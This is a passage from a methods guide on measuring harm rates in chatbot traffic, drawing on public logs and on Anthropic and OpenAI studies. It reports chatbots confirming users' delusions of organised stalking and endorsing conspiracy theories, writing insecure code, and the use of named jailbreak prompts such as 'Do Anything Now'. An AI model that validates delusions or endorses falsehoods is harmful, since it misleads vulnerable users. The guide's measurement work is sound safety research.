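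It is safest to measure false alarms on the traffic that the estimate describes. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends this for impersonation detectors, noting that deliberately difficult harmless examples can make a detector look worse than it is in ordinary use. It also suggests reporting precision for a range of plausible base rates, since analysts seldom know the true one.

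### When the judge reports zero

An analyst can infer little about the true rate of harm from an observed rate of zero without knowing the judge's sensitivity. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an automated agent that takes food and drink orders. The agent's quality check reported no failures in 100 test conversations, but human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects in them. The Rogan-Gladen correction can't recover the missed cases, because it turns an observed rate of zero into an estimate of zero or less, however common the defects are.

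If a judge's sensitivity is known, a count of zero can still set an upper limit on prevalence. The rule of three gives an upper limit on the rate of flagged cases, and dividing that by the sensitivity gives a limit on the rate of all cases. If a judge flags none of 3,000 randomly chosen conversations, the true prevalence is probably below 0.11% if its sensitivity is 90%, but could be as high as 1% if its sensitivity is 10%. If the sensitivity might be zero, the count sets no upper limit.

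The quality check for the ordering agent reported zero failures mostly because of how the developers had connected the system. The LLM judge wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125 of 220 conversations, but the check didn't use them. It reported a failure only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule. The test conversations were computer-generated and included many difficult orders, so the study doesn't show how often real customers encountered these defects. Developers can catch this kind of fault by planting known cases in the data and checking whether the reported count rises.

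## Public logs of volunteered conversations

Even perfect labels describe only the conversations in the dataset. Researchers outside AI companies get most of their real conversations from public logs. Users wrote the prompts in these logs for their own purposes, but the contributors are not a random sample of chatbot users, and some contribute far more than others.

### How researchers gathered the logs

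LMSYS-Chat-1M contains conversations that visitors to the Vicuna demo and Chatbot Arena had with 25 models on a single website in 2023. In the Arena, visitors compared replies from anonymous models and picked the better one. Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh (2026), in *AI Fiction in the Wild*, suspect that this game-like setting changes what people type, since someone testing two chatbots may ask a riddle they wouldn't otherwise ask.

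In *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) describe how they offered people free access to two chatbots in exchange for their data. One ran on GPT-3.5 and the other on GPT-4, and both were on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Users didn't need an account, but they had to agree to data collection and then confirm in a second window that the researchers could publish their data. A later release, WildChat-4.8M, covers conversations up to July 2025 and adds newer OpenAI models such as GPT-4o and o1, according to *Worth the Wait?* (2026).

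ShareChat and sharetrawl use links that people created with a chatbot's "share" button. ShareChat searched the Internet Archive for web addresses in the formats that five services use for shared chats, then downloaded the pages. sharetrawl (2026) extends this to nine services and also searches code repositories, forums and social media.

| Log | Period | Conversations | Users |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | April to August 2023 | 1,000,000 | 210,479 |
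| WildChat, first release | April 2023 to May 2024 | 1,039,785 | 204,736 IP addresses |
| WildChat-4.8M, public version | April 2023 to July 2025 | 3,199,860 | At least 1.8 million IP addresses |
| ShareChat | April 2023 to October 2025 | 142,808 | Unknown, except 4,763 on Perplexity |
| sharetrawl | 2022 to September 2026 | 244,484 | Unknown |

The logs overlap, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than it seems. About 31% of sharetrawl's links came from ShareChat's list, and WildChat-4.8M repeats much of the first WildChat release.

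IP addresses are also a poor guide to the number of people. Someone who chats at home and in a library has two addresses, while a whole office may share one. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) removed 3,099 addresses from WildChat-4.8M that probably belonged to shared networks. Those addresses accounted for about 677,000 conversations, a fifth of the public version.

Many of the conversations in WildChat-4.8M seem to be automated requests. Hicke and Tomlinson found that 39% of all conversations in the log began with the same 500 characters as at least 99 others, which suggests that people were using the free service to automate tasks such as translating recipes or screening job advertisements. The most common template, with 200,698 copies, set up a chatbot called Zexy in a group chat for an online game. When *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative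 LLM Assistants* (2026) filtered out repeated wording from about a million English conversations in this log, only 247,830 remained. To estimate how common a harm is in chats between people and chatbots, an analyst would first have to remove the automated requests from the denominator.

### Published rates of toxic content

Zhao and colleagues ran two classifiers on the first WildChat release: Detoxify, an open model that scores text for toxicity, and OpenAI's moderation service. The two tools gave different rates:

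| Flagged by | Users' messages | Chatbot's replies |
|---|---|---|
| Detoxify | 8.12% | 3.91% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 6.05% | 5.18% |
| Either tool | 10.46% | 6.58% |
| Both tools | 3.73% | 2.50% |

Both tools flagged only 36% of the user messages that at least one of them flagged, so the rate is nearly three times as high when one flag is enough as when both are required. Zhao and colleagues read a selection of messages that only one tool had flagged and judged most of them to be toxic, which suggests that each tool misses many toxic messages.

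The overlap gives a rough idea of how many toxic messages both tools miss. OpenAI's tool flagged 46% of the messages that Detoxify flagged (3.73 ÷ 8.12). If every flag were correct and OpenAI's tool caught 46% of all toxic messages, the true rate would be 6.05% ÷ 0.46, or about 13%. This estimate would be too high if some flags were false alarms, and too low if the tools tend to miss the same messages, which is likely for slang or uncommon languages.

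These rates describe GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and early 2024, not current models. Even within that period, the share of toxic replies fell sharply after OpenAI updated its models in June 2023.

Zhao and colleagues applied OpenAI's tool to 1,000 random examples from LMSYS-Chat-1M, and it flagged 3.08% of users' messages and 4.12% of replies as toxic. *ShareChat* reports rates for users' messages of 4.1% with Detoxify and 2.9% with OpenAI's tool, both about half of WildChat's. Its rates for replies are 1.6% with Detoxify and 3.2% with OpenAI's tool. Users in ShareChat therefore appear more toxic than chatbots when measured with Detoxify, but slightly less toxic when measured with OpenAI's tool.

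The most recent figures come from sharetrawl. A cheap language model screened nearly all of its conversations, and Claude Opus 4.8 scored those that passed the screen from 0 to 100 for harm. The maintainers counted scores of 50 or more as harmful, which gave 14,998 of 243,997 conversations, or 6.15%. They also ran Opus on 2,000 conversations that the screen had rejected, and it flagged one. This is good evidence that the screen misses few harmful conversations, but no human checked Opus's verdicts.

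The 6.15% is a share of conversations, so it isn't comparable with the message rates above. *sharetrawl* also reports a Detoxify rate of 1.69% for individual messages, much lower than ShareChat's. However, sharetrawl counts a message as toxic only if its score is at least 0.5, whereas WildChat and ShareChat use a threshold of 0.1, so the lower rate doesn't show that chats became less toxic.

The most common harm also depends on the tool. In WildChat, 88.51% of the user messages that OpenAI's tool flagged were sexual. In sharetrawl, 84% of the flagged conversations are labeled "misinformation" and 13% are labeled "sexual". Part of the difference may come from what people choose to share, but the version of OpenAI's tool that Zhao and colleagues used had no misinformation category, so it could not have produced sharetrawl's result.

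### Sensitive disclosures and insecure code

Toxicity classifiers are of little use for measuring many other risks, such as users revealing private information. To study such disclosures, Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues (2024), in *Trust No Bot*, drew 5,000 English conversations from WildChat, with no more than one from each IP address. They removed very short conversations and those that began with the same 20 characters as another. They then used a commercial Microsoft tool to detect personal details such as names and email addresses, and GPT-4 to label sensitive topics.

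Mireshghallah and colleagues found personal details in over 70% of the WildChat conversations they examined, even though the dataset's creators had already tried to remove such details. Almost 15% touched on a sensitive topic that the detector was not designed to find, such as sexual preferences or drug use. The 70% figure doesn't measure the share of users who reveal something private, because the detector also counted names of organisations and fictional characters, and sometimes mistook computer code for web addresses. The researchers acknowledge that it's often impossible to tell whether a name in a story belongs to a real person.

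The estimate depends just as much on which topics it includes. Mireshghallah and colleagues assigned 29.9% of the conversations to "academic and education", which includes homework questions, and 4.1% to healthcare. Their headline figure of almost 15% must therefore leave out some of the topics on their list. They checked 20 positive labels for each topic and found that 87% were correct on average, but this check doesn't show how many sensitive conversations GPT-4 missed.

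Mollaeefar, Van Landuyt and colleagues (2026) reported a much lower rate in *Chatbot Confessions*, a later study of shared links. They analysed 100,342 conversations from ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Gemini and found privacy risks in 8,131 of them, or 8%. They deleted the chatbots' replies, used fixed patterns to find items such as phone numbers, and had a language model judge the rest in context. The model looked for private details and scored how sensitive these details were, how easily they could identify someone and how exposed they were.

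The first study counted almost any name, while the second looked for disclosures that created a privacy risk, so the gap between 70% and 8% doesn't mean that people became more careful. The second study also used conversations that people had chosen to share, and some users probably avoid sharing a chat that contains their address. Its method agreed with expert annotators 77.5% of the time. If it were that accurate at deciding whether ordinary conversations contained a privacy risk, wrong labels would outnumber flagged conversations by almost three to one, so the 8% is a rough estimate at best.

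Public logs also let researchers study the code that chatbots write for real users. Earlier studies of the security of such code mostly used prompts that researchers had invented. Khanmohammadi, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *WildCode Revisited*, instead searched 837,989 WildChat conversations and found 82,843 (about 10%) in which ChatGPT had written code. They identified the programming language of each snippet and used several tools to look for security flaws. They also analysed the 34,478 coding conversations in which users wrote in English to see what those users wanted.

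Khanmohammadi and colleagues conclude that the code was often insecure, as the earlier studies had found, and that users rarely asked about security. This confirms that the problem was not an artefact of invented prompts. However, the code came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models that are now several generations old, and the log doesn't record whether anyone ran it on a system an attacker could reach. Python alone accounts for 60,451 snippets in 22,949 conversations, so counting insecure snippets rather than conversations gives more weight to users who asked for many revisions.

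### Who volunteers and who does not

The way conversations are collected affects who takes part. Someone who wants to discuss an abusive partner or a criminal charge may well close a chatbot that asks twice for permission to publish the exchange. OpenAI's tool labeled only 0.05% of WildChat's messages as self-harm, but it is unclear from the log whether conversations about self-harm were rare or took place elsewhere.

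WildChat also attracted people who had reasons to avoid the official product. Mireshghallah and colleagues suggest that some used it for erotic stories or jailbreaks because OpenAI could not trace the requests to them and ban them. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that anonymity may have drawn more toxic content, and that people had posted the link on several Reddit forums. About a quarter of users were located in Russia or China, where OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT. These users may have come for access rather than anonymity, so not all of the bias is towards harmful requests.

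Hicke and Tomlinson measured part of this skew by comparing WildChat-4.8M with a random sample of Microsoft's Bing Copilot users from 2024. Among users active on the fewest days, programming made up 14.5% of WildChat use and 5.1% of Copilot use, while creative writing made up 21.6% of WildChat use and 3.5% of Copilot use. Even WildChat's occasional users had interests closer to those of Copilot's heaviest users. Copilot's audience is also unusual because many people reach it through a search engine, so this comparison does not show how far WildChat differs from chatbot use in general. OpenAI researchers have also tested WildChat against ChatGPT's own traffic.

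Shared links avoid one problem with WildChat. *ShareChat* points out that people may change their behaviour when they know researchers are watching, whereas people who share a link usually decide to do so after the conversation has ended. But their choice of what to share introduces another bias. The sharetrawl maintainers say that people share what is "interesting, impressive, funny, or outrageous". A chatbot's bizarre replies are therefore more likely to be shared than its dull ones, and a humiliating conversation may never be shared.

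Some people who shared links may also not have meant to make their conversations public, such as someone who sent a link to one colleague. Mollaeefar and colleagues note that the services gave little privacy guidance when they introduced link sharing, and that search engines indexed the links. Such accidental publication makes the logs somewhat less selective, but it exposes conversations that people may have wanted to keep private.

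All these differences affect comparisons between logs. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), which compares user behaviour in ShareChat and WildChat, warns that its results reflect a mix of differences in collection, geography and model version. ShareChat's lower toxicity rate could also reflect its users, its chatbots or people's reluctance to publish offensive chats.

### Heavy users and effective sample size

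In July 2026, news sites reported that a tiny group of users had produced most of the fiction in a large log of ChatGPT conversations. One example is InternetUA's *Вчені знайшли найдивнішого користувача ChatGPT* ("Scientists have found the strangest ChatGPT user", 2026). The reports trace back to Gupta and colleagues' study of 573,453 English conversations from the first WildChat release.

Gupta and colleagues used a language model to classify, from the first three exchanges of a conversation, whether the user was asking for fiction, including role-play and erotica. On 300 conversations that all three researchers had also labelled, 97% of the model's positive labels were correct, and it found 94% of the true cases. It classed 34% of the conversations in the log as fiction. Among users who asked for fiction, 2% produced more than 80% of the fiction conversations. When the researchers kept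 only one conversation per user, the share of fiction fell to 7.1%.

The 7.1% figure weights all users equally, so it reflects what a typical WildChat user did better than the 34% figure does. The InternetUA story reports that more than a third of the conversations involved fiction and mentions the 2% figure, but omits the 7.1%.

The same heavy users raise WildChat's toxicity rate. Of the 94,870 English conversations that the classifiers labelled toxic, 67,744 (71%) were fiction. About 35% of fiction conversations were labelled toxic, compared with 7% of the others. If fiction made up 7.1% of the log and these two rates stayed the same, the overall toxic share would fall from 17% to about 9%. Much of the toxicity rate therefore reflects a small group's requests for explicit stories rather than hostile or dangerous chat.

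Heavy users can also change which problem appears most common. Zhao and colleagues counted copies of seven well-known jailbreak prompts. The most frequent was "Narotica", a prompt for sexual stories, with 3,903 uses by 211 users. "Do Anything Now" had the most users, 531, but only 2,337 uses.

Repeated conversations from the same person also make an estimate less precise than its sample size suggests. If someone asks for the same story 800 times, the 800th request adds almost no information about what other people do. Survey statisticians allow for this by calculating an effective sample size, the number of independent conversations that would give the same precision:

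effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here *n* is the number of conversations and *m* is the number from each user. The intraclass correlation, ρ (rho), measures how much more alike two conversations from the same user are than two from different users. The effective sample size is *n* if ρ is 0, but only the number of users if ρ is 1, because all of a user's conversations then have the same label.

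Suppose an analyst labels 10,000 conversations, 20 from each of 500 users, and the within-user correlation ρ is 0.3. The effective sample size is 10,000 ÷ (1 + 19 × 0.3), or about 1,490. If 5% of the conversations are harmful, the margin of error is about 1.1 percentage points, compared with 0.4 points if the analyst ignored the clustering.

The formula assumes that every user contributes the same number of conversations. When they don't, analysts can square each user's number of conversations, add the squares, divide by *n*, and use the result in place of *m*. This gives heavy users more influence. Suppose that 10 of the 500 users wrote 800 conversations each and the other 490 wrote about 4 each. Then 2% of users account for 80% of the conversations, as with WildChat's fiction. The adjusted *m* is about 641, and the effective sample size falls to 52, so an estimate from the 10,000 conversations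 would be about as precise as one from 52 unrelated conversations.

The value of ρ depends on the harm, and analysts have to estimate it from the data. It is probably high for explicit fiction, because the most active writers kept returning to the same plots. It may be lower for harms such as wrong medical advice, which depend more on the question and the chatbot's reply than on the user. Neither ShareChat nor sharetrawl identifies users on most services, so nobody can calculate the correction for those logs.

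### Post-stratification

A larger effective sample would make an estimate more precise, but it would not make the volunteers more typical. Pollsters often deal with unrepresentative samples through post-stratification. They divide the sample into groups, calculate a rate for each, and weight each rate by the group's known share of the target population:

adjusted rate = the sum, over all groups, of (group's share of the population × rate in the group)

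The groups could be countries, languages or chatbots. In sharetrawl, for example, the flagged share is 10.37% for Grok, 4.13% for ChatGPT and 3.49% for Gemini. The combined share for the three services is as high as 6.4% mainly because Grok supplies more than a third of the conversations. If the actual split of conversations were 80% ChatGPT, 15% Gemini and 5% Grok, the adjusted rate would be (0.80 × 4.13%) + (0.15 × 3.49%) + (0.05 × 10.37%), or 4.3%.

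This corrects for having too many Grok conversations, but it assumes that the ChatGPT conversations in the log resemble other ChatGPT conversations. They may not, because the log includes only conversations that somebody shared. Dividing the conversations further by language or topic would help only if people who share links behave like people who don't within each group.

Suppose 10% of a chatbot's users are willing to share their chats, and 0.1% of their conversations mention suicidal thoughts. Among the other 90%, the figure is 0.5%. If both groups chat equally often, the true rate is 0.46%. The log contains only the first group's conversations, so it gives 0.1%. If the two groups have the same mix of countries and languages, weighting by those traits still gives 0.1%. Correcting the estimate would require information about willingness to share and at least some conversations from people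 who refused.

Public logs rarely record the traits that matter most for risk. WildChat includes an approximate location, browser details and the time of each chat, but not the user's age, state of mind or reason for choosing an anonymous service. An analyst could reweight its records to correct for too many Russian users, but not for too many people seeking unfiltered stories. Weighting also can't make these logs represent conversations with AI partners on dedicated companion apps, because none of the logs covers those apps.

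### Missing text and old models

The Allen Institute for AI removed 1.54 million toxic conversations, about a third of the total, from the public version of WildChat-4.8M and keeps them in a separate full version. Removing them protects readers and may discourage misuse, but an analyst who looks for harassment in the public version will find mostly cases that the toxicity classifiers missed.

Hicke and Tomlinson's comparison shows the effect. Pornographic content was the topic of 0.4% of conversations among WildChat's least active users, slightly below the 0.6% for Copilot. Gupta and colleagues labelled 10% of English conversations in WildChat's first release, before toxic conversations were removed, as sexually explicit. The two studies defined their categories differently, and Hicke and Tomlinson counted many stories as creative writing, but someone who saw only the public version could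 wrongly conclude that WildChat users had little interest in sexual content.

Removing whole conversations also removes long ones disproportionately. In WildChat, a conversation counts as toxic if any of its messages is flagged. If each message had a 5% chance of being flagged, independently of the others, a conversation with 2 messages would have a 10% chance of removal and one with 20 messages a 64% chance. Removing long conversations could hide other risks that build up as a conversation goes on. Mollaeefar and colleagues found that the longest conversations in their data had privacy risks 2.5 times as often as short ones.

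Public logs also take time to appear, and chatbots change quickly. By December 2026, the newest conversations in WildChat-4.8M were 16 months old and those in ShareChat were 14 months old. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1-mini account for 90% of the conversations in WildChat-4.8M, so its replies are weak evidence of how current models respond.

The maintainers of sharetrawl update it weekly to reduce this delay, and nearly 105,000 of its conversations date from 2026. But they warn that its mix of services changes depending on which conversations they can find. If Grok's share of the log grows, the overall rate of flagged conversations will probably rise, even if no chatbot has become more harmful.

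## Developers' studies of their own traffic

A developer can sample everything people typed into its chatbot in a given week, including conversations that nobody would donate to researchers or share as a link. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published prevalence estimates based on their own traffic. The rates are so low that small labelling errors could change them a lot, and neither company reports an outside check of its labels.

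### How Anthropic labelled 1.5 million conversations

For *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma and colleagues took a random sample of 1,499,397 conversations from consumer use of Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot, between 12 and 19 December 2025. They looked for three ways in which a conversation could disempower the user:

- Reality distortion potential means that the chatbot could leave the user with false beliefs, for example by agreeing that the government is plotting against them.
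- Value judgment distortion potential means that the user hands moral judgments to the chatbot, such as whether they are a good person.
- Action distortion potential means that the user lets the chatbot make or carry out personal decisions, such as what to text a partner after an argument.

They also rated four "amplifying factors" that might make disempowerment more likely: treating the chatbot as an authority, emotional attachment to it, dependence on it, and vulnerability, such as being in an acute crisis. None of these is a harm in itself. For example, a bereaved person who gets sensible support from Claude can still count as vulnerable.

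Each of the seven scales runs from "none" through "mild" and "moderate" to "severe". For reality distortion, a chatbot's failure to correct a minor error counts as mild, validating questionable beliefs as moderate, and confirming a delusion or supplying fabricated information as severe. Under the instructions, the labeller considers how much is at stake, how confidently the chatbot speaks and whether the user pushes back. Deliberate role-play and ordinary mistakes in code don't count.

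Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, first screened out conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical work, and those in which the user showed malicious intent. That left 110,233 conversations, or 7.35% of the sample. Claude Opus 4.5, a larger model, then rated these on all seven scales. Where it found moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, it also looked for signs that the user had actually been affected.

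To learn what the flagged conversations were about, the team used Clio, a tool for analysing chatbot use without staff reading the chats. Opus wrote a short description of each relevant conversation, software grouped similar descriptions, and a language model summarised each group for the researchers to read.

### What the study found

Opus rated 0.076% of conversations severe for reality distortion potential, or about 1,140 in the sample. About 1 in 300 showed severe vulnerability, which is roughly 5,000 conversations. Signs of actual distortion were rarer:

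| Actual distortion | Share of conversations | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 0.048% | 0.045% to 0.052% |
| Actions | 0.018% | 0.016% to 0.021% |
| Value judgments | None detected | |

The signs of actual harm included users who ended relationships because of a conspiracy theory that Claude had endorsed, and users who sent a message Claude had drafted and immediately regretted it. Sharma and colleagues consider these rates a likely lower bound, because actual harm often doesn't appear in a transcript. But the rates are a lower bound only if the missed cases outnumber the false alarms.

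The most common form of disempowerment seems to depend on the severity cut-off. Among severe cases, reality distortion was the most common, followed by value judgments and then actions. The order is reversed in the groups that Clio produced for moderate and severe cases combined, which contain 13,172 conversations for actions, 7,883 for value judgments and 7,200 for reality distortion.

The overall rate also depends on what people use the chatbot for. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of disempowerment, compared with less than 1% of those about software development. Software made up about 40% of Claude.ai use. If another chatbot had the same rate within each subject, but its share of traffic was 10 percentage points higher for relationships and 10 points lower for software, its overall rate would be about 0.75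 percentage points higher. That is a large difference compared with the overall rate of about 1% to 2% that the group sizes imply for Claude.ai.

This is a problem for the study's own extrapolation. The team applies the rates to a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day and estimates that about 76,000 a day would have severe reality distortion potential and 300,000 would have severe user vulnerability. But chatbots that large probably have different users from Claude.ai. The team expects rates to vary substantially between providers because their models behave differently and attract different people.

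### How well Anthropic checked the labels

To test Opus, one person rated 50 English conversations on all seven scales, which gave 350 ratings. Opus was within one severity level of the human rating 96.3% of the time. That is a loose standard on a four-level scale (none, mild, moderate, severe), because a program that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every rating except "severe". It would score 95% if 5% of the human ratings were severe, and 75% if 25% were. The team deliberately included many conversations that an earlier classifier had rated severe, so Opus probably did better than that program, but it is hard to say by how much.

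According to an appendix, Opus matched the human rating exactly in 260 of 350 cases (74.3%). It was one level off in 77 cases and at least two levels off in 13.

Errors of one level matter because the headline figure counts only severe cases. Suppose 6,000 conversations in the sample truly had moderate reality distortion potential, and Opus rated one in ten of them severe. Those 600 errors would make up more than half of the 1,140 conversations rated severe. Opus could also have rated some severe cases as moderate, which would lower the figure.

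The test was also too small to rule out a serious error in the severe rate. Opus rated only about 1% of the screened-in conversations as severe for reality distortion, so if it wrongly gave that rating to 1% of them, false positives could account for the entire 0.076%. By the rule of three, ruling out an error rate that high would take about 300 non-severe conversations with no mistakes. The team used 50 conversations for each scale, some of them severe, and took them from chats that users had rated with a thumbs up or down rather than from the random sample.

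The screening step is less of a concern. In a test on 5,000 conversations with user ratings, Haiku screened out 12% of those that Opus rated moderate or severe on any scale. If it missed the same share of severe reality distortion in the main sample, the corrected rate would be about 0.086% instead of 0.076%. But this test compares one Anthropic model with another, so it can't reveal cases that both would miss. Haiku also kept 21.6% of the user-rated conversations but only 7.35% of the random sample, which suggests the two sets are quite different.

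For signs of actual distortion, the team adjusted its instructions until Opus's labels matched their own on "a handful of positive examples". They argue that a classifier prone to false alarms would have made many obvious mistakes when they searched a larger set of conversations for these examples. This is somewhat reassuring, but a rate of 0.048% is only about 720 conversations in 1.5 million, so a few hundred mistakes could change it substantially without being obvious to someone looking for a handful of good examples.

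Clio's summaries provide another check on the labels. They describe one group of severe cases in which Claude told users that mundane events were proof of organised stalking, with replies such as "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN". Such cases are hard to explain as labelling mistakes, so false alarms are unlikely to account for the whole rate. But the summaries also revealed errors. Among the conversations flagged because users treated Claude as an authority, the second most common pattern was users demanding that Claude call them "Master", which is the opposite. One group of users labelled moderately vulnerable consisted mostly of people writing role-play about characters in crisis. The team also found that the summaries sometimes misrepresented the conversations.

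Some judgments would be difficult for any labeller who sees only a transcript. In one of the instructions' severe examples, a user suspects that their husband is poisoning them, and the chatbot calls the concern "very serious" and encourages the user to leave immediately. Whether the chatbot's response distorts reality depends partly on what the husband is doing, which neither Claude nor Opus can check.

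### Why the trend is weaker evidence

Sharma and colleagues also report that moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June 2025. Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited period, so the team couldn't draw a random sample for each month. Instead, they used more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down, which Anthropic keeps for longer.

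People choose which conversations to rate, and their reasons can change. Suppose users rate 1,000 conversations in a month, of which 30 are disempowering and 400 are complaints about wrong answers. If a better model halves the number of complaints, users rate only 800 conversations, and the disempowering share rises from 3% to 3.75% even though the number of disempowering conversations is still 30. The team mentions this possibility, and also that users may have become more willing to disclose their troubles.

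Subjects such as relationships became more common in the rated conversations, but the rates also rose within those subjects, so the change in subjects can't explain the whole increase. The timing roughly matches the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but the rates rose over several months rather than all at once, and the team does not attribute the increase to any model.

Users also gave a thumbs up more often to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential than to conversations in general. Anything that changes how often satisfied users leave a rating, such as a redesigned button, could therefore affect the trend. The one-week sample avoids these problems because users didn't decide which conversations entered it. But it can't show whether the rate was rising or whether a week in mid-December is typical of the year.

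### OpenAI's estimates for ChatGPT

Anthropic's study treats each conversation separately, so it can't say how many people were affected. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives rates for users as well as messages:

| Possible sign of risk | Users active in a week | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal thoughts, planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
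| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The two suicide figures use different definitions. The user rate covers only explicit indicators of potential planning or intent, while the message rate also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan. A user rate based on the broader definition would be at least 0.15%, and probably higher. Readers therefore can't use the two figures to work out how many messages a typical at-risk user sends.

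Some users also appear in more than one row, so adding the rows gives an upper limit on the total. The sum is 0.37% of users, which would be the total if nobody were in more than one row. If everyone in the first two rows were also in the third, the total would be 0.15%.

OpenAI calls the figures an "initial analysis", warns that they may change materially, and notes that small differences in measurement can have a large effect on estimates of events this rare. A footnote explains that a system that catches a useful share of true cases has to tolerate some false alarms, and compares this to screening for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. But OpenAI publishes no margin of error, sensitivity or false positive rate, so readers can't work out how much measurement errors might affect the figures. It also doesn't say whether it subtracted an estimate of false alarms before publishing.

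More than 170 clinicians advised OpenAI, wrote ideal replies and rated the replies of different models. Those who rated replies agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time. This figure measures agreement about how well ChatGPT responded and does not show whether OpenAI had correctly identified users at risk.

The same post reports that an update reduced the rate of replies that fell short of OpenAI's standards by 65% in mental health and suicide conversations, and by about 80% in conversations showing emotional reliance. These are estimates for real traffic, unlike the post's scores on deliberately difficult test cases. But OpenAI doesn't give the rates before and after the update. A 65% reduction could mean a fall from 20% to 7% or from 1% to 0.35%, and 20 times as many people would still receive a poor reply in the first case.

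### How 0.15% becomes 1.2 million people

ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users when OpenAI published its estimates. The technology newsletter Platformer multiplied this total by each rate and got 560,000 people with signs of psychosis or mania, 1.2 million with a potentially unhealthy bond to the chatbot, and 1.2 million whose conversations indicated plans to harm themselves.

The multiplication is correct and usefully conveys the scale of the problem, but it makes a rough percentage look like a count of people. Because of rounding alone, a rate reported as 0.07% could be anything from 0.065% to 0.075%, or between 520,000 and 600,000 people.

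News headlines then dropped some qualifications. Dawn's *Over a million people every week show 'suicidal intent' on ChatGPT* leaves out the word "potential". ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* describes a broader group than the one OpenAI counted, because someone can discuss suicide for an essay, or after losing a friend, without intending self-harm. Probably well over 1.2 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide in some way.

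False alarms could change the count much more than rounding does. Suppose OpenAI's system wrongly flagged 0.1% of users who had shown no sign of suicidal planning. Nearly all of the 800 million users are in that group, so about 800,000 of the 1.2 million would be false alarms. The table shows how the split changes with the false positive rate:

| False positive rate | People wrongly flagged | People correctly flagged |
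|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 1,200,000 |
| 0.01% | 80,000 | 1,120,000 |
| 0.05% | 400,000 | 800,000 |
| 0.1% | 800,000 | 400,000 |
| 0.15% | 1,200,000 | 0 |

If the 0.15% is the uncorrected share of users flagged, the false positive rate could be anywhere from zero to about 0.15%. With a much higher rate, the system would have flagged more people. The 0.1% in the example is an assumption, not an estimate of how OpenAI's system performs.

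With a false positive rate of 0.1%, the number of people at risk would still be higher than 400,000, because the system also misses some cases. The true number would be 500,000 if the system caught 80% of all cases. If it caught only a third, the true number would be 1.2 million, which would match the headline figure by coincidence.

False alarms can inflate per-user rates more than per-message rates, because each user sends many messages. If one flagged message is enough to flag a user, and the system wrongly flags 0.002% of harmless messages, someone who sends 50 harmless messages a week has about a 0.1% chance of being wrongly flagged that week, while someone who sends 500 has about a 1% chance. Such a system would make heavy users look more distressed than light users even if they were not. OpenAI doesn't explain how it uses messages to classify a user, so it is unclear how much this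 problem affects its figures.

Even an accurate count would not show that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress. Platformer compares OpenAI's figures with estimates from the National Alliance on Mental Illness that nearly a quarter of Americans have a mental illness each year, and that 12.6% of those aged 18 to 25 had serious thoughts of suicide in 2024. The estimates are yearly rates of having a condition or a thought, while OpenAI's figures are weekly rates of revealing one to a chatbot, so the gap between them doesn't show that ChatGPT users are unusually healthy.

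### Later figures on teenagers

In October 2026, OpenAI published its first report on how teenagers use ChatGPT. Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that teenagers spent less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, and that fewer than 2% used it for more than three hours without a break. It gives no figures on mental health.

An average can hide a small group of very heavy users. If 2% of teenagers used ChatGPT for three hours every day, they would add only 3.6 minutes to the daily average for all teenagers. Some teenagers could therefore depend heavily on the chatbot even if the average is low, and they are the users most relevant to a study of emotional reliance.

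OpenAI also reported that teenage users took a break or ended the chat within five minutes in nearly half of the conversations where a break reminder appeared. Many conversations end within any given five minutes anyway, so OpenAI would need to compare these conversations with similar ones without a reminder to find out whether the reminders work.

OpenAI's *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026) reports that, in any one week, nearly 9 in 10 teenagers on ChatGPT use it to learn, look things up, build skills or get work done. This figure sets no upper limit on how many teenagers also have risky conversations, because a teenager who asks for help with algebra on Monday and talks about self-harm on Thursday would be among the 9 in 10.

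OpenAI's *Helping teens learn, plan, and shape the future of AI*, which accompanied the October figures, puts the number of ChatGPT users at 1.2 billion. This total can't reliably be combined with the 2025 rate of 0.15% to estimate how many people now show signs of suicidal planning each week, because OpenAI doesn't say there that the 1.2 billion are weekly users, and the rate is a year old. The calculation would give 1.8 million people, but the apparent increase of 600,000 would come entirely from the larger user count.

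The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, published the same day as the report, was much less favourable. The institute, part of the nonprofit Common Sense Media, tested ChatGPT with more than 4,000 prompts. Its testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, and received no parental alerts. OpenAI replied that the safeguards can take hours to take effect after accounts are linked. According to Geo News, Common Sense Media answered that some of the accounts had been linked for long enough, and that alerts arrived only for accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations.

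A dozen test accounts can show that a safeguard sometimes fails, but not how many real teenagers it fails to protect. OpenAI could estimate that number from its traffic, but the published figures on time spent don't measure it.

### What access to the whole population is worth

Random samples of production traffic include people who would never volunteer, which solves the problem that weighting could not solve for public logs. They are also large enough to contain rare cases. A harm that occurs in 0.05% of conversations would appear about 750 times in a sample the size of Anthropic's.

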